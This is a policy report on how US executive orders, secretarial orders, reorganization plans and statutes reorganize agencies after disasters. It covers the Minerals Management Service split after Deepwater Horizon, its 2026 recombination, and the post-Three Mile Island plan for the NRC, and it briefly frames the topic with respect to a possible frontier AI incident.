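# Executive orders and statutes as ways to reorganize government after a disaster, and what they imply for frontier AI

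## What orders and statutes can each change

After a disaster, the United States government often changes which office is responsible for the hazard. It did so after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010. It can make such a change by order or by statute. An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch, based on the Constitution or on powers that a statute gives the president. A secretarial order is a directive from the head of a department that reassigns work and authority within that department. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto.

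A president or a secretary can sign an order within days, while a bill has to get through two chambers and their committees. But an order can only move existing powers between offices. A good deal of this reorganization needs no vote in Congress, whereas only a statute can give an official a power that nobody in government held before, such as the power to forbid a company to sell a product. After a serious incident involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the government might have to decide both which office should hold its existing powers over these systems and whether those powers are enough.

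### How a power reaches the official who uses it

Federal agencies have only the authority that Congress gives them. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) traces Congress's control over agencies to its lawmaking powers under Article I of the Constitution, which let it create agencies and offices inside them and design their basic structure. A statute that creates a power often names the official who will hold it. For example, Congress gave the power to inspect meat to the Secretary of Agriculture (Congressional Research Service, *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*, 2025).

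Attorneys General have held since 1823 that when a law requires a particular officer to perform a duty, no other officer can lawfully perform it. But a Secretary of Agriculture cannot personally inspect every slaughterhouse, so Congress routinely allows officials to delegate their legal powers to subordinates, and these delegations can be revoked. In 1981, a Secretary of Agriculture used a memorandum to create the service that inspects American meat.

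Courts tend to let officials delegate their powers unless Congress has specified who may receive them. In *United States v. Touby* (1990), a federal appeals court allowed the Attorney General to give the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration the power to put new drugs under temporary control. No statute mentioned that delegation, but a general permission to delegate covered it. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), a wiretap law allowed applications from the Attorney General or an Assistant Attorney General he had designated, but the Attorney General had given the job to his executive assistant. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use the evidence. In *Halverson v. Slater* (1997), an appeals court applied the same reasoning to the Secretary of Transportation, who had permission to delegate certain duties to the Coast Guard but had given them to another body.

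### Why a secretary can redraw a department's bureaus

A secretary's freedom to rearrange a department depends on how much of the department's authority the secretary holds. In early 1950, some subordinate officers still held statutory authority independently of their department heads. President Harry Truman called these arrangements "patchwork exceptions" in a message to Congress (Truman Library, 1950). He argued that the public and Congress already held secretaries accountable for everything in their departments, so secretaries should have the legal authority to match.

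Truman sent Congress a set of reorganization plans, which would take effect unless Congress rejected them. The Senate rejected his plans for the Treasury and Agriculture departments, but those for Interior and Commerce took effect on May 24, 1950. The procedure for submitting such plans lapsed in 1984.

*Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1950* covers the Interior Department and is about a page long. Its first section transfers to the secretary all the functions of every other officer, agency and employee of the department. It exempts hearing examiners, who had their own functions under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a government corporation in the Virgin Islands. The second section lets the secretary authorize any officer, agency or employee of the department to perform any of these functions, and change the arrangement "from time to time". The last section lets the secretary move records,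 property, staff and unspent money within the department to carry this out. *Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950* does the same for the Commerce Department in nearly identical words, exempting hearing examiners, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Inland Waterways Corporation.

Such a plan gives a bureau's powers to the secretary, who delegates work to the bureau's staff and can reassign it to a different group. *Executive Branch Reorganization Initiatives During the 112th Congress* (Hogue, 2011) names the Interior plan as the authority for two reorganizations of offshore drilling. In 1982 the secretary set up the Minerals Management Service to lease and regulate offshore oil and gas. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, another secretary began dividing its functions among three new units.

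Secretaries also rely on 5 U.S.C. § 301, the housekeeping statute, which lets a department head issue regulations on how the department distributes and performs its business. The best judicial support for combining this statute with a reorganization plan is *Willy v. Administrative Review Board* (2005). The Secretary of Labor had created a board that no statute mentioned to decide whistleblower appeals. A federal appeals court upheld the board, citing the housekeeping statute and Plan No. 6 of 1950, the Labor Department's version of the Interior and Commerce plans.

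The reorganization plans themselves are legally secure. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a single chamber of Congress could not block executive action by its own vote, which cast doubt on every plan that had taken effect under a procedure allowing such a vote. Congress then ratified all of those plans by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) recounts.

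Congress can still take away a secretary's freedom to reorganize. It can create a bureau by name or give a function to a particular office, and Hogue notes that a secretary's general authority does not override such provisions. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, Congress exempted the Federal Emergency Management Agency from the Homeland Security secretary's power to reorganize.

### What the president can reassign

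Congress gives some powers directly to the president, such as those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many economic sanctions, and the power to approve certain civil rights regulations. Under 3 U.S.C. § 301, the president can assign any such function to the head of a department or agency, or to any official whose appointment needs Senate consent. The assignment must be in writing and published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president can revoke it at any time. In 1980 an executive order gave the power to approve those civil rights regulations to the Attorney General, and any later president could give it to someone else.

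Section 301 does not cover a power that Congress has given to a department head, such as the Secretary of Energy. Congress can therefore keep a function in the department it chooses by assigning it by statute to that department's head instead of the president.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by issuing a new one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) gives the example of a rule on labor notices. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Congress can end such a cycle by codifying an order, which means writing its contents into statute. It can also ratify an order less directly. The Supreme Court has found ratification where Congress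 later appropriated money based on an order or referred to it in legislation.

### The limits of an order

The leading case on presidents who exceed their powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Truman tried to avert the effects of a steelworkers' strike by ordering the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued and won. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the authority for such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. In 1947, while working on the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had considered and rejected government seizure as a way to settle labor disputes.

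Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which Richards sets out in detail. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action, because the president then has both his own authority and everything Congress can delegate. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", and whether he can act may depend as much on circumstances as on legal theory. Presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other methods of seizure and Truman had not used them.

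Presidents can have considerable room to act in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied them authority. Before 1910 presidents had issued at least 252 orders reserving public land without a specific statute authorizing them, and in 1915 the Supreme Court accepted the practice because Congress had gone along with it. Congress later legislated on the subject, and presidents lost that broad implied power.

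A president who wants to bind private firms by order needs legal authority, which in domestic matters nearly always comes from a statute. Some statutes grant broad powers. The Defense Production Act, for example, authorizes the president to make companies give priority to defense contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Donald Trump invoked it in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to keep meat and poultry processors operating. Such an order uses a power Congress granted decades earlier, though it can appear to create a new one. A legal challenge would depend on whether the statute's text covers the new use.

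The president also generally cannot move functions that a statute assigns to one department. Six months after September 11, White House lawyers asked about putting border control under a single Cabinet member. The Department of Justice answered in *Centralizing Border Control Policy Under the Supervision of the Attorney General* (2002) that the president generally could not transfer the functions of an agency Congress had created within one department to another department without an act of Congress. The president could, however, set one border policy for the whole government and direct a single Cabinet member to lead and coordinate the agencies in carrying it out. As Hogue points out, a known weakness of coordination is that the coordinator may lack control over the other agencies' budgets.

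Money is the third obstacle. The Constitution leaves appropriations to Congress, and when Congress funds a specific body to do a specific job, the executive branch generally cannot give the money to another body without legislative permission. Hogue writes that a president who uses section 301 to reassign a presidential power from one department to another likewise cannot move the funds between budget accounts unless Congress has authorized the transfer. A president also cannot attach new conditions to grants without Congress's authorization. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, finding that Congress had not delegated that power over spending.

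### One bureau, three changes

Imagine a Bureau of Product Testing in the Commerce Department. Congress has authorized the secretary to test hazardous products, publish the results and promote the industry's exports. An earlier secretary created the bureau by order to do all three, and companies submit their products voluntarily. Then a product that passed the bureau's tests kills several hundred people, and an inquiry finds that the managers who ran the tests also had export targets.

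Suppose the secretary wants to split the bureau so that testers no longer answer to promoters. A secretarial order is enough, because both functions belong to the secretary and no statute mentions the bureau. The secretary can set up two offices, delegate testing to one and promotion to the other, and divide the staff and unspent funds between them. An appropriations act might prevent this, since Congress sometimes forbids a department to spend money on reorganizing, as it did with the Department of Homeland Security from 2007. If Congress had created the bureau by name, the secretary would need a statute to abolish it.

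The inquiry would prefer to move testing to the Department of Energy. That requires a statute, because Congress gave the function to the Secretary of Commerce, and neither the secretary nor the president can transfer it to another department. If Congress had instead given the power to the president, who then delegated it to Commerce under section 301, a new executive order could delegate it to Energy, though the budget would stay with Commerce until Congress allowed it to move. Energy might also have its own statutory authority to conduct testing, which the president could direct it to use. If neither applied, the president could name the Secretary of Energy to coordinate testing policy while each department kept its own legal powers.

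Finally, suppose the secretary wants companies to obtain a license before they sell. The secretary's authority to test and publish does not include authority to forbid sales. If no other statute gives any official that authority, the president has no such power to delegate or transfer, and Congress has to create it. A president who imposed licensing by order would be acting without statutory authority, as Truman was when he seized the steel mills, and the order would be even harder to defend if Congress had already considered licensing and chosen something milder. Under the last version of the old reorganization plan procedure, in FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 905*, a plan could not have created this power either, because it could not authorize an agency to exercise a function that the law did not already expressly authorize.

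The president would still have some influence over companies that sell to the government, as the union notices show, but a company with no federal contracts would be unaffected. Courts can also limit this influence. In 1996 an appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

The boundaries are less certain in practice than in the hypothetical because courts decide few of these disputes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that challengers have trouble showing standing, the personal stake a court requires before it will hear a case, and observes that Congress and the executive branch often settle such disputes by compromise. An order of doubtful legality may stand for some time because nobody has standing to challenge it.

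### Formal and functional survival

A reorganization can survive formally or functionally. A body survives formally if it still exists in law, even if it has lost its staff, money or work. Functional survival means that it still does its assigned work, with the staff and money it needs. A statute strongly protects a body's legal existence, since only another statute can repeal the first. It protects the work much less, because the work also depends on appropriations and on officials willing to carry it out.

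The Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency, nearly lost its programs and funding while it still existed in law. Congress had required it to run its grant programs through June 1975 but had funded them only through June 1973. In January 1973 Richard Nixon announced that he would request no money for the agency for the following year, and its head told grant recipients to begin phasing out their programs. A federal district court stopped the early shutdown, ruling that an agency head could not end a program that Congress had ordered to continue, or abolish the agency itself. Litigants raised this point in court again in 2025. The ruling protected the office's legal existence but did not fund it for the next year.

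The Secretary of the Interior broke up the Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon and did not need a vote in Congress to do so. The Interior Department continued to lease and regulate offshore drilling through the units that replaced the agency.

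## The secretarial order that split the offshore regulator, and the one that reversed it

### An agency created to collect royalties

James Watt, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of the Interior, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by secretarial order on January 19, 1982. The agency, which later regulated the Deepwater Horizon rig, had no founding statute.

Watt's main concern was royalties, the share of production that companies owe the government when they extract oil and gas from federal land and waters. *Reform in Real Time*, Christopher Carrigan's study of the 2010 reorganization, describes decades of complaints that the Interior Department collected too little. The Geological Survey, a scientific agency, ran royalty collection separately in each of 11 regional offices. A commission reported in 1982 that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the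 Survey could not stop companies from removing oil without declaring it. Watt signed his order two days before the commission published its report, according to *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue 2010).

Watt put the new agency in charge of collecting royalties on all federal leases. He also gave it responsibility for offshore leasing and drilling regulation, which the Survey had shared with the Bureau of Land Management. Congress did not vote on the reorganization, but it funded MMS for the following year. In 1982, the House Appropriations Committee endorsed the change and blamed the old division of work among too many offices for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

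By 2010 MMS had about 1,700 employees and a budget of about $348 million, and it collected some $13 billion a year. Congress had funded it for 28 years without establishing it in law. The secretary appointed its director without Senate confirmation, although the heads of the two other bureaus under the same assistant secretary needed it.

### 29 days to sign, 500 days to carry out

On April 20, 2010, an explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in mid-July. On April 30, Ken Salazar, Barack Obama's Secretary of the Interior, set up a board of senior officials to review offshore oversight. He signed Order 3299 on May 19, while oil was still flowing and before the board delivered its findings in September.

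The order divided MMS into three. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would plan offshore development and sell leases. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would inspect rigs, investigate accidents, levy penalties and suspend unsafe operations. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue would collect royalties. The final text of the order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), cites only section 2 of Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1950 as its legal authority. The order gave BSEE no powers that MMS didn't already have.

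| Date | Step | Days after the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| April 20, 2010 | Explosion on the Deepwater Horizon | 0 |
| May 19, 2010 | Salazar signs Order 3299 | 29 |
| June 18, 2010 | Order 3302 renames MMS | 59 |
| October 1, 2010 | The revenue office opens | 164 |
| October 1, 2011 | BOEM and BSEE open as separate bureaus | 529 |

Order 3302 changed only the agency's name, to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. Three days later Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, took over as director. A single agency still handled leasing, safety and royalties.

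The department's implementation plan of July 14 explains why the rest took so long. The revenue division could move almost intact, but leasing and safety staff worked in one offshore division whose functions the planners called "tightly interconnected". The plan allowed six months for analysis and consultation, followed by at least twelve months of phased separation from January 2011. The department finished a few months ahead of that schedule, but carrying out the order still took 500 days, about 17 times as long as it took to sign the order after the blowout. Even then, the separation was incomplete because an August 2011 amendment had postponed BSEE's takeover of inspections for offshore wind and other renewable energy until there was enough activity to justify the move.

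Salazar also needed money, which his order could not provide. The day before he signed it, Senator Lisa Murkowski pointed out that splitting MMS in two would require reprogramming funds through the appropriations process (Snow 2010, *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*). Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds. In September Obama asked for another $91 million, part of it from higher inspection fees, and for permission to open new accounts and move funds among them during the reorganization.

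The department met more legal resistance when it tried to bind oil companies. In May 2010 it suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court in New Orleans blocked the suspension as too broad, and the department replaced it with a narrower one that had much the same effect. In October the same court struck down a safety notice to companies because MMS had not first invited public comment, as the Administrative Procedure Act required. By then the department had put much of the notice into an interim rule on drilling safety. A second rule, published a day later, required companies to have safety management systems, which had been voluntary. Both rules rested on the department's existing statutory authority over offshore drilling and did not depend on how Salazar arranged the bureaus.

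### The conflict of interest

Salazar justified the split by saying that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). The missions conflict because an agency that sells leases and collects royalties does better when companies drill more and sooner, while a safety regulator sometimes has to delay or stop drilling. If one director is responsible for all three missions, and Congress and the White House mostly ask about production and revenue, the director may put those ahead of safety before anyone outside the agency hears of the conflict.

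Hogue separates this conflict of mission from the personal conflicts of interest that had already made MMS notorious. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported on a group that accepted royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine of the 19 employees under investigation had accepted many gifts from industry, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Ethics rules and discipline are the obvious remedies for such misconduct, and Salazar had announced the end of the program in 2009. After the spill, public discussion often treated the two problems as one.

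A national commission that Obama appointed agreed with Salazar about MMS's structure. It concluded in 2011 that combining leasing and safety had led "inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and had left the agency more open to outside pressure. Norway and the United Kingdom had separated the two functions years earlier.

The separation Salazar ordered was fairly limited, though. BOEM and BSEE had different directors, but both reported to the same assistant secretary, who had supervised MMS. Only the revenue office moved to a different assistant secretary. On May 18, Senator Barbara Boxer asked Salazar whether safety should be handled entirely outside MMS, to break its culture of "good old boys and girls". A bill that Representative Darrell Issa had introduced in 2009 went further in one respect. It would have moved MMS out of the Interior Department, but kept all its functions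 together.

### Was structure the problem?

Carrigan doubts that it was, at least for royalties. The revenue staff worked in Colorado and were mostly tax and business specialists, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. The two sides were so separate that they had trouble sharing production data, which hurt royalty collection. The misconduct of 2008 was on the revenue side. In a seminar that The Regulatory Review summarized, Carrigan suggested that regulation had, if anything, got in the way of revenue collection.

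He puts more weight on political pressure from outside the agency. From 1982 through 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 through 2009, they testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land. During those years Congress waived royalties to encourage deepwater drilling and ordered MMS to offer millions of acres for lease. George W. Bush and Obama both moved to open more of the coast to drilling. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure from Congress and the White House.

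Carrigan also argues that the split changed little in practice. He relies partly on a 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BOEM and BSEE continued to share a computer system and a New Orleans office. A senior official told GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau. The team that planned the separation had identified 49 points at which the bureaus depended on each other, and it arranged for them to keep sharing information at those points. Carrigan calls the breakup largely symbolic. He thinks the symbolism had some value because it met a short-lived demand for action without locking the government into a structure it might regret.

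Carrigan's case is stronger on royalties than on leasing. Revenue and safety were already separate before the spill, so formally separating them could not change much. Leasing and safety shared a division, and there his evidence shows that the reform was weak, but not that the conflict was harmless. Carrigan himself finds that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average. He attributes this to the difficulty of balancing conflicting goals against the need to coordinate.

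GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE's continuing internal restructuring had made limited progress in improving its investigations, and that the bureau still relied on policies and procedures from before the spill. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List. According to GAO, BSEE began a program in 2012 to identify the riskiest production facilities and inspect them more closely, but halted the pilot in 2016 because the risk model and the inspection instructions had serious flaws. Headquarters had not made good use of advice from regional staff who had tried similar inspections before. *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill* (Richards and Doyle, 2020) reported that current and former employees described a demoralized agency whose staff distrusted its leaders.

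None of this shows that the split made offshore drilling more dangerous. The new bureaus, new rules, extra money and closer attention all arrived at about the same time, so the effect of the split itself is hard to isolate. In September 2010, while still planning the separation, Bromwich warned that "[m]ultiplying organizations does not by itself solve problems."

Some evidence suggests that separation helped. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) that a separate BSEE put a safety official in the regular meetings between the department's political leaders and its bureau heads. Before the split, offshore safety had come up at that level mostly after accidents. He thought a merged agency could give safety the same prominence if its managers wanted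 to. An academy review covered by Petroleum News also supported keeping BSEE independent, while noting that it and BOEM still had to work closely together.

### Why the split never became law

On May 18, the day before he signed Order 3299, Salazar told a Senate committee that an agency of MMS's size and importance should not exist "by fiat of a secretarial order". He asked Congress for an organic act, a law that establishes an agency and defines its duties. Murkowski agreed and wanted the Senate to confirm the directors of both new agencies.

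Representative Nick Rahall had already introduced the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act, or CLEAR Act, in September 2009, seven months before the spill. His original version would have merged MMS with the oil and gas program of the Bureau of Land Management, because he thought splitting the work between the two agencies lost royalties. Carrigan found no bill from before the spill that proposed to break MMS into its parts. After the spill, the House rewrote the CLEAR Act to abolish MMS and create three bodies much like Salazar's, except that they would cover federal land as well as federal waters. The House passed it on July 30, 2010, by 209 votes to 193.

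In the Senate, the parties disagreed less about reorganization than that vote might suggest. Jeff Bingaman's committee had approved a bill requiring the secretary to set up three separate bodies, two for offshore leasing and regulation and one for revenue. Majority Leader Harry Reid and Minority Leader Mitch McConnell each included the same provisions in their own spill bills. But on August 3 Reid announced that the Senate would not vote on his bill before the summer recess, according to the blog post *Senate Shelves Energy Bill Until After August Recess* (2010). *What will Gulf spill yield in Washington?* (Loy, 2010) says Senate Democrats had to call a "timeout". That Congress enacted none of the bills. Two more bills to create separate bureaus were introduced in 2011, but Congress did not enact those either.

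One reason is that the CLEAR Act combined the reorganization with more divisive proposals. It would also have imposed tougher drilling standards and made oil companies pay the full cost of cleanup and damages, according to ENR's *House Votes for Tougher Offshore Drilling Standards*. Some industry groups opposed it, and House conservatives complained that it was full of unrelated policies and would raise energy costs. A senator who supported the split could still have had good reasons to vote against the bill.

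The public also lost interest quickly. Carrigan counted 20 *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles that mentioned offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In May, Gallup found that Americans prioritized the environment over energy production by 16 percentage points. By the following March, they prioritized energy production by nine points, the largest margin in its favor that the poll had recorded.

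Salazar's speed may have hurt his own request for a statute. In November 2010, Hogue set out the argument that Congress did not need to act because the secretary already had. The order had dealt with the most visible complaint about MMS, and leaving the structure out of law kept it flexible for later administrations. Hogue also gave the opposing argument, that Congress should decide how to organize functions this important.

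If the House version of the CLEAR Act had become law, a secretary could not have merged leasing and safety by order. But a statute can still leave a secretary room to change an office by order. In 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee in the Interior Department to plan and oversee reform of the funds the department manages for American Indians. Two years later the secretary used an order to give that office day-to-day financial work as well, which arguably changed its character. The secretary could do this because the 1994 law did not forbid it.

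### Order 3451

Ryan Zinke, Donald Trump's first Interior Secretary, publicly considered merging BOEM and BSEE in 2017 but left them separate. On April 3, 2026, during Trump's second term, the Interior Department under Secretary Doug Burgum announced a phased plan to combine them as the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA). In *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), the department promised to coordinate leasing, permits and inspections better while keeping every existing protection. Burgum signed Order 3451 on July 10, and it took effect immediately.

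In the Interior Department order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum relied on the 1950 plan, as Watt and Salazar had. He cited section 5 of the plan, on transfers of staff and money, as well as section 2. He also cited the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main statute on offshore drilling.

The order gives the MMA all the functions, staff, assets and legal authority of BOEM and BSEE. One director is now responsible for leasing, environmental review, inspections and enforcement, under the same assistant secretary who had supervised both bureaus. Burgum revoked Order 3302, the 2010 renaming order, and replaced any parts of Order 3299 that conflicted with his order.

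Two results of the 2010 reforms stayed in place. The revenue office remains separate and keeps its own assistant secretary, which Burgum said would avoid future conflicts of interest. The offshore safety and environmental regulations, including the post-spill rules on blowout preventers and safety management systems, also remain in force, now under the MMA.

Burgum's main reason for the merger was duplication. He argued that the bureaus had separate executives, administrative offices and computer systems, although they shared a mission and already had offices in the same cities. He also thought one agency could move specialists around more easily and would serve the administration's plans for "energy dominance" and critical minerals. He described a workload of nearly 2,000 active leases, nearly 1,300 offshore structures and more than 12,000 inspections a year.

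He also challenged the case for the 2010 split. According to the order, reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies" within MMS. That account is incomplete because, although the companies' failures on the rig were the immediate cause, the national commission also found that combining leasing and safety had weakened MMS, and it recommended separating them. Carrigan's research supports Burgum better, though much of it concerns the revenue function, which Burgum kept separate. The evidence on leasing and safety, the two functions he joined, is more divided.

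The merger was not complete when Burgum signed the order. The directors and staff of BOEM and BSEE could keep any operational authority they needed until the MMA director told them otherwise. The director has nine months, until April 10, 2027, to settle the agency's structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. Burgum also told the director to expand and modernize inspections and to report on that work within a year.

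### Objections and later events

More than a week after the announcement, several senators still seemed unaware of the plan, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*. Several Republicans supported it as what they saw as streamlining. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the department, accused Burgum of ignoring a legal duty to notify Congress in advance.

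On July 8 four Democrats sent GAO a letter asking it to investigate whether the department had set measurable goals for the merger, and whether the new agency would have the staff and scientific expertise to oversee drilling and seabed mining. They warned that the merger might collapse a "firewall" between development and safety. GAO said it was still deciding whether to take the work (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The national commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Burgum signed the order two days after the letter.

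Environmental groups repeated the commission's argument about conflicting missions. In NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, Taryn Kiekow Heimer, an ocean energy specialist at the group, also accused the administration of weakening the well control rule, one of the protections adopted after the spill. The Interior Department promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on its public page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. That promise covers the transition, and this administration or a later one could still amend the rules through normal rulemaking.

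James Noe, an energy industry lobbyist, denied that oil companies had pushed for the merger. He told Northey and Stevenson that people had discussed reuniting the bureaus ever since the split. A lobbyist for the seabed mining industry was more enthusiastic and expected faster decisions. Juliette Kayyem, who worked on the federal response to the spill, objected to speed as a goal because she believes safety rules for dangerous industries are supposed to create some friction.

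Staff cuts are probably a more immediate threat to safety work than the reorganization. The two bureaus together employed about 1,500 people under Joe Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026. The administration proposed cutting that to 874, and its budget request would have reduced the bureaus' funding by 42 percent. In 2025 BSEE's top safety official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that his office had fallen "below sustainable levels" of staff. The administration put him on leave after the comment made news. Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and would find savings in offices such as communications and human resources.

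On July 16, six days after Burgum signed the order, the MMA proposed leasing more than 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa for mining, although the territory's governor opposed deep-sea mining (MarineLink, *US Proposes Seabed Mining Lease of Blocks Off American Samoa*, 2026). The November 19 auction drew $6 million in high bids. It was the first offshore sale of critical mineral leases in United States history, according to Schuler's *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale* (2026).

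### How long the split lasted

The decision to separate leasing from safety stood for 16 years, 1 month and 21 days, from Order 3299 to Order 3451. The department took 500 days to divide the bureaus, so BOEM and BSEE worked separately for 14 years, 9 months and 9 days, from October 1, 2011, to the merger order of July 10, 2026. MMS had existed for 28 years and 4 months when Salazar ordered its breakup.

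The split survived three changes of president, though one administration considered reversing it. It is harder to say how long the separation lasted in practice. BSEE still had its own director in early 2026, but the two bureaus had lost about a third of their combined staff, and their daily work had never been fully separate. Only the revenue office remains from Salazar's three-way division, and it too exists under a secretarial order.

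## Reorganization plans after Three Mile Island, a route that lapsed in 1984

Three Interior secretaries cited the 1950 reorganization plan when they rearranged offshore regulation. Presidents can no longer use the procedure that produced it. That procedure let a president propose moving a function out of the office to which Congress had assigned it, which an executive order generally cannot do. Under most versions, the proposal took effect unless Congress rejected it before a deadline. Jimmy Carter submitted the last such plan in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

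### What happened if Congress did nothing

Congress first granted this authority in 1932, at Herbert Hoover's request, and renewed it on and off until 1984. The president sent a plan to both chambers, and Congress had a limited time to stop it, 60 days in the first version. The Congressional Research Service traces how Congress repeatedly changed the requirements for stopping a plan.

| Version | What Congress had to do | Result if Congress did nothing |
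|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Either chamber could reject the plan | Plan took effect |
| 1933 | Pass an ordinary law to block it | Plan took effect |
| 1939 and 1945 | Both chambers had to reject it | Plan took effect |
| 1949 to 1981 | Either chamber could reject it | Plan took effect |
| 1984 | Both chambers had to approve it, and the president had to sign | Plan failed |

The older plan procedure favored the president because his proposal took effect unless opponents won a majority against it before the deadline. Members who didn't care either way helped him by doing nothing. Under the ordinary process, inaction kills many bills, because a committee ignores them or the Senate runs out of time, as it did with the offshore drilling bills in August 2010.

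Congress sometimes rejected plans. Hoover submitted 11 reorganizations in December 1932, after he had lost the election, and the House rejected all of them the next month. Between 1939 and 1980, presidents submitted 115 plans, of which 93 took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of the 22 that failed, submitted under Lyndon Johnson, would have concentrated the Tariff Commission's administrative work in its chairman. Carter's plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a similar change.

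### Five commissioners in an emergency

On March 28, 1979, a small malfunction at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania started an accident that partly melted a reactor core. Two weeks later President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate. Its chairman, Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, described its work in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979).

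The NRC, which licensed and regulated the plant, had five commissioners. One provision of law made the chairman its principal executive officer, while another gave every member "equal responsibility and authority in all decisions and actions". The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) explains that when a governor asked for advice in a crisis, no single commissioner could answer for the agency until all five had deliberated. The law also prevented them from delegating their emergency powers to one member.

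The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended replacing the five commissioners who led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator from outside the agency, who would be confirmed by the Senate and serve at the president's pleasure. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found that a single administrator would solve the leadership problem, but that policy might change abruptly with each new appointee, while a stronger version of the existing commission would keep the benefit of deliberation.

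Carter announced his decision on December 7, 1979, in remarks published as *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*. He said he agreed with "the letter and the spirit and the intent" of Kemeny's recommendations, but he kept the five commissioners and promised a reorganization plan to strengthen their chairman. Keeping the commissioners also let him use a plan. Since 1977 the law had barred plans from abolishing an independent agency, so replacing the commissioners with a single administrator would have required a bill.

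### What Plan No. 1 of 1980 changed

Section 3 of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* gave the chairman all of the commission's functions in an emergency at a particular licensed facility. The chairman could declare the emergency, issue orders, decide specific policies, and advise state officials and the public without waiting for a vote. He had to follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other members informed as far as conditions allowed, and give them a full report afterward. He could also delegate these functions to another commissioner or to staff.

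Outside emergencies, the five commissioners still made policy, wrote rules and decided cases. The chairman took charge of most other business, and the staff's executive director now reported to him.

The plan gave one of the five commissioners the emergency powers that all five had held collectively. It created no new power over nuclear plants. Carter also wanted the government to help pay for outside groups, chiefly local communities, to take part in licensing cases. The White House explained that a plan "cannot create new substantive authority" of that kind, so Carter asked Congress for $500,000 instead. He used an executive order to set up a committee that would advise him on progress in nuclear safety.

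The commission opposed the plan and predicted that it would "worsen, rather than improve" the agency. John Ahearne, who was serving as chairman while Carter looked for an outsider, presented this view to Congress in *Statement of John F. Ahearne, Chairman, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, but he disagreed with it and had preferred a single administrator.

The commission worried mainly that an outvoted chairman could still steer safety policy by choosing the staff and controlling what information reached the other commissioners. Because the president could remove a chairman from that post, the White House might gain influence over an independent regulator without the public seeing it. The White House replied that the chairman would have to work within policies set by all five members.

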